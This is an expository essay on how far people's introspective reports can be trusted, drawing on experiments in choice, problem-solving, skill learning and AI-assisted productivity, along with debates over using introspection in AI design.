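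*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, defends introspection on different grounds. It returns to the stockings and argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might introspect correctly that she felt each pair, thought the last one smoothest and settled on it. The position of the stockings may explain why the last pair seemed smoothest, but it was not something she could observe in herself. The paper also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and recollection for introspection, and so unfairly count errors in a shopper's later explanation against introspection.

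This seems right about the shopper, and it fits Ericsson and Simon's reply that people cannot remember a comparison they never made. But it defends introspection by limiting what introspection can tell us. Someone who wants to become a better shopper, or a better mathematician, needs to know what influenced her choices, and the paper leaves that to other methods.

### A test with a hundred choices

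Checking a report about a mental process requires an independent account of that process. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, estimated this account for each participant from a hundred choices. Each choice was between two homes to rent or two films, and a table described both options by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They knew to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't know they would have to report it.

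People can combine the same information in different ways. Suppose that a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.6 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.8. This invented example shows how the method can change the choice:

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up weight × score | 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49 | 0.375 + 0.16 = 0.535 | B |
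| Look only at the most important attribute | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Count the attributes equally | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | B |
| Give each attribute's full weight to the home that is better on it | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

The last three are common heuristics. Some of them can be combined, which gives six possible methods. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. Under the old assumption, a renter who truthfully said she looked only at size might have seemed wrong.

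The researchers looked for the method and weights that best explained each person's choices, penalizing methods flexible enough to fit almost anything. The models allowed for some inconsistency but assumed that a person was more likely to pick the better home as the gap between the two grew. The procedure identified the right heuristics more than 80% of the time when tested on simulated choosers whose methods were known. After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, read plain descriptions of the heuristics, and said which they had used.

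| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Participants who named the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could score perfectly just by naming it. Excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, so most of the accuracy must have come from elsewhere. People knew much less about their method of choosing. They did better than the roughly 17% expected from guessing, so they clearly knew something, but more than half named the wrong method.

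High accuracy alone would be consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's view. They expect common-sense theories to do well when the influences are noticeable and plausible, and the table showed everyone nine such influences. The remaining two studies therefore added 421 observers, bringing the total to 1,144 people. Each observer watched all hundred choices of one earlier participant, then tried to say how that person had made them. Unlike the choosers, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

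The choosers still did better, with average correlations for the weights of 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, against about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. This result meets a harder version of the test Nisbett and Wilson set in 1977, because the observers in their test had only a general description to go on. If the choosers had merely inferred their weights from their choices, the observers should have matched them.

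Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation but do not claim to have proved it. A chooser might instead know from past experience that she hates small homes. However, people with more experience of choosing homes or films reported their weights no more accurately, and observers did no better when their background was similar to the chooser's. The accurate reports might also come from knowledge of attention, which Nisbett and Wilson always allowed that people have. Someone who spent a hundred trials looking mainly at the size row knows that she did. Whether that counts as knowing a process depends on a definition that nobody has settled, but it is useful knowledge about how she chose, and the observers did not have it.

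The results for the weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three guessed as high as 0.80, and senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. The specialists predicted the choice of method almost exactly, but the sceptical view of introspection had evidently led many of them to underestimate what people know about their own priorities.

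However, individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's ratings of their own insight on questionnaires did not predict their accuracy. A theorist's feeling that she knows her own thinking unusually well is therefore not evidence that she does.

The task was also easy in several ways. Participants saw each home's attributes in a table, which buyers of real homes usually don't, and making a hundred similar choices may push people towards simple strategies that they can easily describe. The researchers also did not test whether participants could report an influence from outside the table, such as each home's position on the screen. They suggest a future experiment that uses subtle visual cues to shift people's choices and then asks them what changed. Until someone runs it, the shoppers who denied that an item's position had affected them provide better evidence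 about hidden influences.

### Choosing from a list and solving a new problem

People's reports are therefore most trustworthy when they describe considerations the person deliberately weighed, especially over many similar choices. They are much less trustworthy about influences that people never thought of as reasons, such as a hint or the order of items on a table. The reason someone gives for a single choice falls between the two. It may preserve part of what the person was thinking, as the remark about the smiling face did, but neither the speaker nor the listener can easily tell which part.

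This is encouraging for some claims about how people improve their own thinking. Suppose the researcher who talks herself through problems has to choose between two proof methods she already knows. She cares about length, difficulty and whether the method will work on other problems. After enough such choices, she could probably say with some accuracy that she mostly chooses the easier method. If she wanted to change that habit, her report would be a reasonable place to start.

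Inventing a third method is a different task. Morris and colleagues gave their participants the attributes, so nobody had to discover that the size of a home might matter. In Maier's experiment, the hard part was seeing that a hanging cord could be used as a pendulum, and people who had just seen it could not say what had led them to it. People's accuracy in reporting how they weigh listed attributes would tell us little about this kind of discovery. Any argument about self-improvement that depends on a mind finding better ways of thinking also depends on this kind of discovery.

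Mathematicians have described the same gap in their own work. Nisbett and Wilson quote Henri Poincaré, who had put his mathematics aside to travel. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that two sets of transformations were identical, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. Poincaré could say exactly where he was when it came, and there is no reason to doubt him. Maier's solvers could also have said where they were when their idea came, yet most of them never mentioned the man who had walked past and set the cord swinging less than a minute before.

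## The case for using introspection only to suggest hypotheses

Most of Maier's solvers could not say what had prompted their idea, but the idea still worked. Many scientists who distrust introspection likewise allow it to suggest what to investigate. In a 1923 attack on introspection that Ericsson and Simon quote, the psychologist Karl Lashley wrote that it "may make the preliminary survey", but that "the chain and transit of objective measurement", a reference to surveyors' measuring tools, must follow. On this view, introspection can give a fair idea of how a process works, but that idea needs objective testing before anyone relies on it.

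Ericsson and Simon thought that using reports only as a source of ideas had made psychologists careless, since it then hardly matters how an experimenter collects them. Researchers had published little about how to collect reports, and they condemned remarks made during a task along with the trained introspection of the old laboratories. The complaint is fair for the study of human minds, but people who build programs have less reason to worry, because they can run the program and see whether it works.

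### From a felt heuristic to a tested algorithm

Grosse wrote his 2013 essay after reading about a program by the mathematician Tim Gowers and the computational linguist Mohan Ganesalingam. The program wrote routine proofs that a mathematician can produce without backtracking. Gowers and Ganesalingam had based it partly on how they solved simple examples themselves. Standard theorem provers were far more powerful, but they wanted to understand how people find such proofs.

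Besides the objections described earlier, that people idealise their own thinking and that computers differ from brains, Grosse considers two more. One is that researchers already have the outline of a solution to most problems that interest them, and introspection won't fill in the details. The other is that it is hard to predict which other problems an introspective strategy will solve. As an example of idealised thinking, he mentions the cognitive scientist Jeff Shrager, who spent three years training as a molecular biologist. Cognitive scientists had called analogies between distant fields fundamental to scientific discovery, but Shrager couldn't find any during his training.

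Grosse replies that plenty of hard problems still lack even an outline of a solution. He largely accepts the other objections, but thinks they show only that introspection can't establish that an algorithm works. It can still supply ideas, as can experience with algorithms and published research on minds and brains. For example, he asked himself how a researcher finds a suitable statistical model, because hardly anyone had worked out how to make a program search for one. He would not ask himself how he would factorise a matrix, because good methods for that already exist.

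One answer was that researchers fit a simple model, look at what it fails to explain, and add something to explain the rest. An analyst with ten years of a shop's monthly ice-cream sales might fit a straight line for growth, subtract it, and notice that what remains rises every summer. She would then add a yearly cycle, subtract that too, and look again. Grosse and his co-authors used this strategy in a program that searches for models. The program started each larger model from the settings it had found for the smaller one.

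He also wanted to know why such habits work, and proposed four steps for finding out:

1. Work out what regularity the heuristic exploits.
2. Check whether existing algorithms already exploit it.
3. If they don't, devise one that does.
4. Justify the new algorithm with mathematics and experiments.

In the ice-cream example, the regularity is that growth and season add together, so the analyst can deal with them one at a time. Knowing this, she can also predict where the habit will fail. If the summer peaks get bigger as the business grows, subtracting a straight line leaves a cycle that keeps changing size, and a fixed yearly cycle won't fit it. The first step therefore partly answers the worry about which problems an introspective strategy will solve. At the second step, she would find that an established technique called boosting already fits each new piece of a model to the errors of the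 earlier ones. If she did reach the fourth step with something new, she would no longer mention how anyone thinks when arguing for it.

Freed (2017), in *A role for introspection in AI research*, defends introspection using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where ideas come from, and the context of justification, where people test them. Freed compares an AI developer to a teacher who looks inward to find out how she does something before showing a pupil. Because the pupil has the same kind of mind as the teacher, the comparison suits Freed's aim of building human-like machines for work such as caring for the elderly better than it suits AI in general.

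### The triangular light bulb

In "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", the 2002 paper mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky asks readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges and a bulb on its square base. Others might see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He then describes what he noticed on the way to the image and what he did not:

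| Step | What he glimpsed | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what "triangular" should change | Nothing | Why it changed the shape and not, say, the colour |
| Applying a flat shape to a solid object | A flash of conflict | How his mind detected the conflict and turned the triangle into a pyramid |
| Making the pyramid out of glass | A sense that the sharp edges could cut someone | How the edges became smooth |
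| Seeing the result | The finished image | Most of the process that drew it |

He estimates that all this took less than a second. He guesses at some of the hidden steps. For example, his mind may have tried several shapes related to triangles at once and kept the best fit, but he says he can't rule out other explanations. He also warns that glimpses this brief are even less reliable than ordinary introspection, and that the exercise is "not intended as evidence for a theory". He uses it to introduce ideas that he argues for separately, and Lashley would have had little reason to object to that. When he claims that people form mental images in the brain's visual areas, for instance, he cites an experiment in which imagined pictures produced weak afterimages.

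Even if every glimpse was mistaken, the exercise does support a modest conclusion. Readers end up picturing something they have probably never seen, so something in their minds must have combined the two ideas. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against programs that store "lightbulb" as a bare label linked to other labels. He compares their designers to people who want a computer to add but don't know how addition works, so they enter each sum as a separate fact, such as that twenty-one plus sixteen is thirty-seven. They would need eighteen billion billion entries to cover every pair of numbers that a 32-bit processor can add. He admits that the comparison doesn't prove that real AI projects failed for this reason.

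The paper is less careful about what belongs at the centre of a mind. Just before the exercise, Yudkowsky considers which part of human thought would be central in a mind designed from scratch. He picks *deliberation*, his name for the process that people observe through their inner speech. It seems to him the most complex part of thought and the part responsible for most of what thought accomplishes, and he expects it to be even more central in an AI than in people. The choice matters because the last part of the paper discusses how such a mind might improve itself.

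Here Yudkowsky uses introspection to do more than suggest a hypothesis. Inner speech stands out partly because people can hear it, which is weak evidence of how much mental work the process behind it does. The same paper states that people perceive only the highest levels of their minds, and the light bulb example involves complicated mental work without any inner speech. Yudkowsky says he is proceeding cautiously, and he means the process behind the mental sentences, not the sentences themselves. His choice was reasonable as a hypothesis, but to show that deliberation does most of the mental work in people, let alone in a machine, he needed the kind of evidence he had given for mental images.

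### Explaining a mind without pointing to one

By 2008, Yudkowsky had turned against this way of designing minds. His essay *Dreams of AI Design* argues that living inside a mind for decades does not teach anyone how minds work, because people cannot sense nearly all of what their brains do. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood and that this made people calmer and more contemplative. A designer who believed him might try to make a computer contemplative by chilling it. But she could predict what a contemplative computer would do only by imagining feeling contemplative herself and expecting the same of the machine. The essay calls this *empathic inference*. It also criticizes more modern-sounding explanations on the same grounds, such as the idea that contemplation emerges from a large network of neurons.

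Chess shows what a better explanation looks like. Saying that a chess program should make good moves, and that good moves are the ones likely to win, doesn't bring a designer any closer to writing it. She needs something like *minimax search*, in which the program looks ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move that leaves it best off. The essay's test is whether a designer can explain what an AI does, and why it will work, without using humans as an example. An algorithm that had reached Grosse's fourth step would pass this test, but deliberation as the 2002 paper introduces it would not.

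*My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, describes how he changed his mind. After he put a draft of the 2002 paper online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that his view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too hard to build, because engineers wouldn't understand it while building it. He later came to see this as an excuse. People who understand flight can build a flying machine in almost any shape, but those without that understanding suppose it needs feathers.

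He writes that his view finally changed because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect forced certain outcomes without any thought or evolution. Until then he had mostly contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The third case led him to ask what all three had in common. He concluded that each restricts the future to a narrow range of possibilities, and he called anything that does so an *optimization process*.

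This account is itself a report on a mental process, written years later. He says in it that his memory of the period has faded and that others have already corrected him once, so it is weak evidence of what changed his mind. His change of mind also doesn't show that deliberation would be unimportant in an AI. The new idea came from his imagination too, and the relief he describes feeling when he reached it is no evidence that it is right. The new idea's advantage is that it applies to natural selection, which has no thoughts or feelings to imagine.

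The AI researcher Drew McDermott suggested a simpler safeguard in 1976. In a passage quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he warned that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He called names like UNDERSTAND *wishful mnemonics*. He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post named after McDermott's paper, notes that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he ridiculed.

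Many of these names come from introspection. Suppose a programmer notices that she learns by reflecting on her mistakes, so she writes a routine called REFLECT, which rereads the program's last answer and replaces any word that appears twice. If she had called it G0034, nobody would think it reflected on anything. Similarly, if the 2002 paper said "G0034" instead of "deliberation", a reader would want to know what G0034 computes before agreeing that it belongs at the centre of a mind.

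Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise a similar objection to calling the text that language models write before an answer "thinking" or a "reasoning trace". They accept that writing this text improves performance. But the usual training rewards correct answers and doesn't guarantee correct steps, so the text can help without resembling the steps a person would take. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) also warns that researchers can easily overstate how much this text contributes to the answer. The success of models that write out steps therefore suggests that inner speech was a good place to look for ideas, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right about deliberation.

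### What a report is worth as evidence

*Dreams of AI Design* praises Bayes's theorem as a real explanation because it lets us calculate whether something counts as evidence instead of relying on a vague feeling that it does. The same calculation can test the rule that introspection may suggest hypotheses but never support them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a psychologist is considering the hypothesis that scientists usually solve a certain kind of problem by drawing an analogy with another field. Before hearing any reports, the psychologist thinks the hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true, which is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

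A month after making a discovery, a scientist tells her that an analogy led him to it. People like such stories, so he might well tell one even if the discovery had happened another way. She puts the chance of hearing this story at 90% if the hypothesis is true and 75% if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is 90% divided by 75%, or 1.2. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises them to 0.51, a probability of 34%.

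Suppose she had instead recorded him thinking aloud, and he had mentioned the other field unprompted just before he found the solution. She puts the chance of this at 40% if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is now 4, which raises the probability of the hypothesis to 63%.

| Evidence, each time starting from 30% | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
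| One explanation given a month later | 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| One think-aloud recording | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Ten later explanations, all independent | 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 | 2.65 | 73% |
| Ten later explanations that repeat one folk theory | 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |

The last two rows show why agreement can mislead. If ten scientists arrive at their explanations independently, she can multiply the ratios. But they may all have picked up the same popular idea about how discoveries happen. In that case, once she has heard the first explanation, she should expect the other nine whether or not the hypothesis is true, so they add no evidence. The job-applicant experiment suggests this is a real danger, because students and observers gave nearly the same explanations, including the wrong ones.

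Introspection can therefore sometimes support a hypothesis, and a good think-aloud record can support one considerably. But the psychologist must not count the same observation twice. If she settled on 30% because she remembered making her own discoveries by analogy, she has already used that memory. Her final figure also doesn't settle the transfer question.

### Hypotheses that nobody thinks of

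Researchers can't use Bayes's theorem to evaluate a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, because they haven't assigned it a probability to update. If they get their ideas from introspection, they may never consider the processes that introspection fails to reveal, and testing the ideas they do have won't necessarily fix this.

The history of AI gives this objection some support. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that traditional AI had started from thought and reason, which people know about only through introspection, and had therefore concentrated on tasks like planning and problem-solving. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, built a model of their surroundings, used it to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. They were extremely slow, even in rooms that their designers had arranged to suit them. Much of the computing time went to perception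 and model-building, and relatively little to planning. Looking around a room feels effortless to people, so the designers would not have learned from introspection that perception would be the hard part.

Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks with fewer built-in ideas now perform much better. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, concludes from such cases that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. The field's vocabulary may also have made alternatives harder to see. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a blog post on McDermott's phrase, quotes Phil Agre, who argued in the 1990s that vague use of words such as "planning" kept designers from imagining anything beyond their existing techniques.

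Introspection was not the only influence. Brooks blames much of the narrowness on the design of the computers researchers used. He also warns against copying biology too closely, since evolution leaves behind structures that are no longer useful. Freed adds that developers often contaminate their introspection with what they have studied, such as mathematical methods, so some of the ideas they seemed to find by introspection may have come from textbooks. Sutton objects to building such ideas into systems, which is different from testing them and dropping the ones that fail.

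Refusing to use introspection can also narrow the search for hypotheses. In *Introspection in Problem Solving*, Jäkel and Schreiber (2013) think that research on problem-solving has stalled partly because introspection is widely rejected. They describe a computer scientist who wanted to ask participants about their strategies for a new set of problems. An experimental psychologist advised collecting performance measures instead of verbal reports. A study with only performance measures might miss the difference between the two Tower of Hanoi solvers described earlier.

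The sensible response is to get ideas from several sources, as Grosse recommends, and to test them. This works well when failures are easy to see. The early robots were obviously slow, and by the mid-1980s Brooks and others were building robots that managed without a complete model of the world. Someone reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist yet has no such failures to learn from. If she considers only the methods of improving a mind that she can imagine using herself, her argument may seem complete even though it leaves out the method the machine would use.

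## Do people notice how they themselves improve?

The student who learns French verbs by testing herself might tell a friend that she has got better at learning them, that she now learns twice as many in an evening, and that self-testing is the reason. She could be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. Her test scores would show whether she had improved and by how much, but not whether self-testing was the cause.

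Someone who generalizes from her own progress to how minds improve relies mostly on her claim about how she improved, which is also the hardest claim for her to check.

### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

Anyone who notices that the 24s cancel can answer 18 + 24 − 24 without calculating. In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) gave German second graders problems like this to find out whether children know when they have discovered the shortcut. They tested 39 children and followed the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session, seeing them weekly for eight weeks.

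The experimenters filmed and timed each answer, then immediately asked the child how he or she had reached it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) explains how they combined this evidence. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and reported not adding or subtracting, the experimenters counted the answer as a conscious use of the shortcut. If the child was just as quick but claimed to have done the sum, they counted it as an unconscious use.

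Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported it. They took an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious use, and under three seconds on the problem where it occurred. The four-second limit guarantees some of that drop, but children who were merely getting quicker at sums would probably have sped up more gradually.

In one group, which received only problems that the shortcut could solve in four of the sessions, 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it. They evidently had the words to describe it. But a child who thought that skipping the sum was cheating might also have claimed to have done the sum, and solution times alone can't rule that out.

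Siegler and a colleague, Roberto Araya, later wrote a program that reproduces the delay. It can report a method only when the number of times it has used the method, multiplied by the method's average duration, passes a threshold. If the threshold is 11, a 12-second calculation passes it on the first use, but a 2.5-second shortcut doesn't pass it until the fifth. They designed the program to fit the children's results, so the fit is weak evidence that children work this way. If they do, a faster shortcut would take more uses to report, because each use gives them less time to notice it. Ericsson and Simon had explained why people can't report methods they have practised for years, but these children couldn't report a new one.

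A parent who heard only the children's explanations would have dated the discovery a few problems too late, and so would have looked in the wrong place for what prompted it. The parent might also have overestimated how much had changed. When the children in the same group came back a week after first reporting the shortcut, fewer than 35% used it on any of the first four problems. Most had to rediscover it, and by the end of the session more than 90% were using it.

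### Feeling close to an answer

People working on a problem often feel that they are getting close to a solution. If they are using means-ends analysis, the feeling should be informative, because they keep comparing where they are with where they want to be. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether it is by having people mark how close they felt every 15 seconds, on a line running from "cold" to "hot".

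The first experiment, with usable data from 19 people, compared puzzles that people solve in steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, with puzzles that seem to depend on a single insight. In one insight puzzle, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver must say when they covered half of it (day 59). Warmth rose more gradually on the step-by-step puzzles, although the difference was modest.

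The second experiment compared insight puzzles with school algebra. Before starting, students ranked five problems by how likely they thought they were to solve each within four minutes, and estimated their chances. Of 73 students, 48 provided usable rankings. The last two rows of the table give a correlation in which 1 means a student's ranking always put solved problems ahead of unsolved ones, and 0 means it did not help predict which problems they would solve.

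| | Algebra | Insight puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Problems students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Problems they solved | 55% | 34% |
| Accuracy of students' own rankings | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy of a ranking by how many students solved each problem | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Students had some idea which algebra problems they would solve but almost no idea which insight puzzles they would solve. An outsider who knew only how the class had done could have predicted each student's results better than the student could, which is the opposite of what we would expect if students had privileged access. The class results included the student's own, but those made up only about 2% of the total.

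During the last minute before a correct answer, people's ratings of warmth, or how close they felt to the answer, rose steadily in algebra but barely moved on the insight puzzles. In an earlier experiment by Metcalfe, ratings rose by no more than one point out of ten before the answer on 78% of the problems that people solved correctly. Ratings rose more steadily before wrong answers, so a growing sense of closeness was, if anything, a sign that the answer would be wrong.

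Metcalfe and Wiebe then suggested defining an insight problem as one where warmth jumps. That would make it true by definition that insight gives little warning. Their results don't have this flaw, because they chose the puzzles mainly from earlier research, before anyone had rated them.

A person looking for a better way to think can put some trust in her feeling of progress if the search is like algebra, where each step brings her closer to the answer. She can trust it much less if she has to see the problem differently, and she may not know in advance which kind of search she faces.

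### Skill without an explanation

People who have clearly improved may still be unable to say how. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, they chose how many workers to employ to try to keep output at 9,000 tons. They did not know that output (in thousands of tons) was twice the number of workers (in hundreds) minus the previous output, plus or minus a small random amount.

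The rule is hard to discover because the same decision can produce different results, depending on the previous output. Suppose output is 6,000 tons and a manager hires 900 workers. Ignoring the random part, output rises to 12,000 tons. If she keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to 6,000, then rises to 12,000 again.

Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Instruction improved their answers but not their control of the factory. Within each group, the better managers did not tend to give better answers. People could see output settling near the target, so they had good grounds for saying that they had improved, but they could not explain how.

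They may have known more than the questions revealed. A manager might remember that hiring 800 workers had worked well the last time output was 6,000, and act on that memory without being able to state a rule. Ericsson and Simon had criticized questions that miss this kind of knowledge. Berry and Broadbent also found that instruction did improve control when people had to think aloud as they worked, so knowledge in words could help, but people had to apply it to the decision they were making.

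Experts have a similar difficulty when they teach. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the lessons left out about half of the actions and nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

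The comparison covered only three surgeons and a list of five decisions. A teacher may also skip a step because it seems obvious or because the student can see it. But the comparison could also underestimate how much the experts leave out, because the list came from interviews with surgeons and could not include any step that all of them failed to mention.

### The feeling of learning

Learners also have to judge which methods work for them. In *Learning Concepts and Categories* (Kornell and Bjork, 2008), 120 students studied paintings by twelve unfamiliar artists. They saw the paintings of six artists one artist at a time, and those of the other six mixed together. When they then tried to name the artist of paintings they had not seen before, they got about 60% right for the artists they had studied mixed together and about 35% for the others.

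After the test, the researchers asked the students which arrangement had helped more. Most had done better when paintings by different artists were mixed, yet most said that seeing several by one artist in a row had been at least as good. Seeing them in a row probably makes the artist's style feel familiar quickly, while mixing feels harder but makes the differences between artists easier to see.

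Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found the same reversal in Harvard physics classes, in *Measuring Actual Learning versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom*. They randomly assigned 149 students to either a polished lecture or a class on the same material in which students worked on the problems themselves, then swapped the groups for the next topic. After the active class, students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower. Half a standard deviation is roughly the difference between the middle of the class and the top third.

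Students in both kinds of class correctly felt that they had learned something, but they misjudged how much, by enough to rank the two methods in the wrong order. A learner who keeps whichever method feels more productive can therefore discard the better one. If the French student went by feeling, she might well give up self-testing and return to rereading, because self-testing exposes the verbs she has forgotten.

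### Developers' estimates of time saved

Experienced professionals have made a similar mistake about a tool they used every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen software developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. They first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

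The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The times came mainly from the developers' own records of how long they spent on each task. Taken together, these records contradicted the developers' overall impression. Ericsson and Simon would have expected the task records to be more accurate. No developer could have noticed the slowdown on any single task, because nobody did the same task both ways.

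As in the job-applicant experiment, people who had only read about the work erred in the same direction as the developers who had done it. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and both groups expected AI to reduce the time by nearly 40%. The developers' estimate barely changed after months of experience, so they may have been reporting a general belief about AI more than anything they had observed.

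The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed. In 74 analysed screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share reviewing the AI's work, waiting for it, or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. An hour might feel shorter when more of it is spent waiting, though the trial did not test this.

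The size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR's range is 2% to 39%, and *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that similar trials could plausibly show anything from a large speedup to a large slowdown. The reanalysis estimated a 66% to 79% chance that the average effect was a slowdown. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is better established. As METR (2025) pointed out, even a 2% slowdown is far from the speedup the developers believed in.

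### Speed and self-estimates since the trial

The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no change.

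METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

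METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoided the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. That figure measures the gain from a newer model over an older one on a single task, not how much faster people now work with AI than without it.

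Self-estimates have risen considerably. The original developers' estimate of a 20% time saving amounts to working 1.25 times as fast. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast. Respondents typically put the gain in the *value* of their work lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an hour building a dashboard that would once have taken a week, and count a week saved, even though the project hardly needed the dashboard.

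These estimates could be roughly right, since the tools have improved greatly, but METR had reasons to doubt them. It looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. As of May 2026, the 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared developers' estimates with measurements of the same people.

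Other survey results are less consistent. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. But METR's respondents thought their gains had grown over a similar period. The surveys had different respondents and questions, which may explain the difference. Developers may also have got used to AI and no longer had a clear idea of what work was like without it.

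The error also occurs outside programming. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,691 people did simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. People overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them and underestimated how often they had used it. Using it once also made them more likely to use it again, which reinforced their overestimate of the time saved.

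AI companies have a particular interest in this question because they want to know whether AI is speeding up their own research. Anthropic has surveyed its staff about this, with fewer than 20 respondents for some models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much other evidence from inside the company. METR suggests that companies that use surveys ask managers or people who study productivity, rather than the individuals whose work is in question. In METR's own survey, its staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have had less to gain, but METR weakly favours the view that their estimates were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, they corrected their estimates using public evidence rather than by examining their own work more carefully.

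### What people report well

People who misjudge their improvement can still know a good deal about their work. The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed but were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They had seen how long many earlier tasks took, but never how long a task would have taken under the other condition.

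Children can also say how they solved a problem, if someone asks right away. Siegler cites earlier research in which children as young as five reported their strategies accurately, and asking did not change how they worked. His own argument depends on this accuracy, because if children's explanations were usually unreliable, a quick answer followed by "I added them up" would not be evidence of an unconscious discovery. The adults who evaluated homes and films for Morris and colleagues also knew a fair amount about their own priorities.

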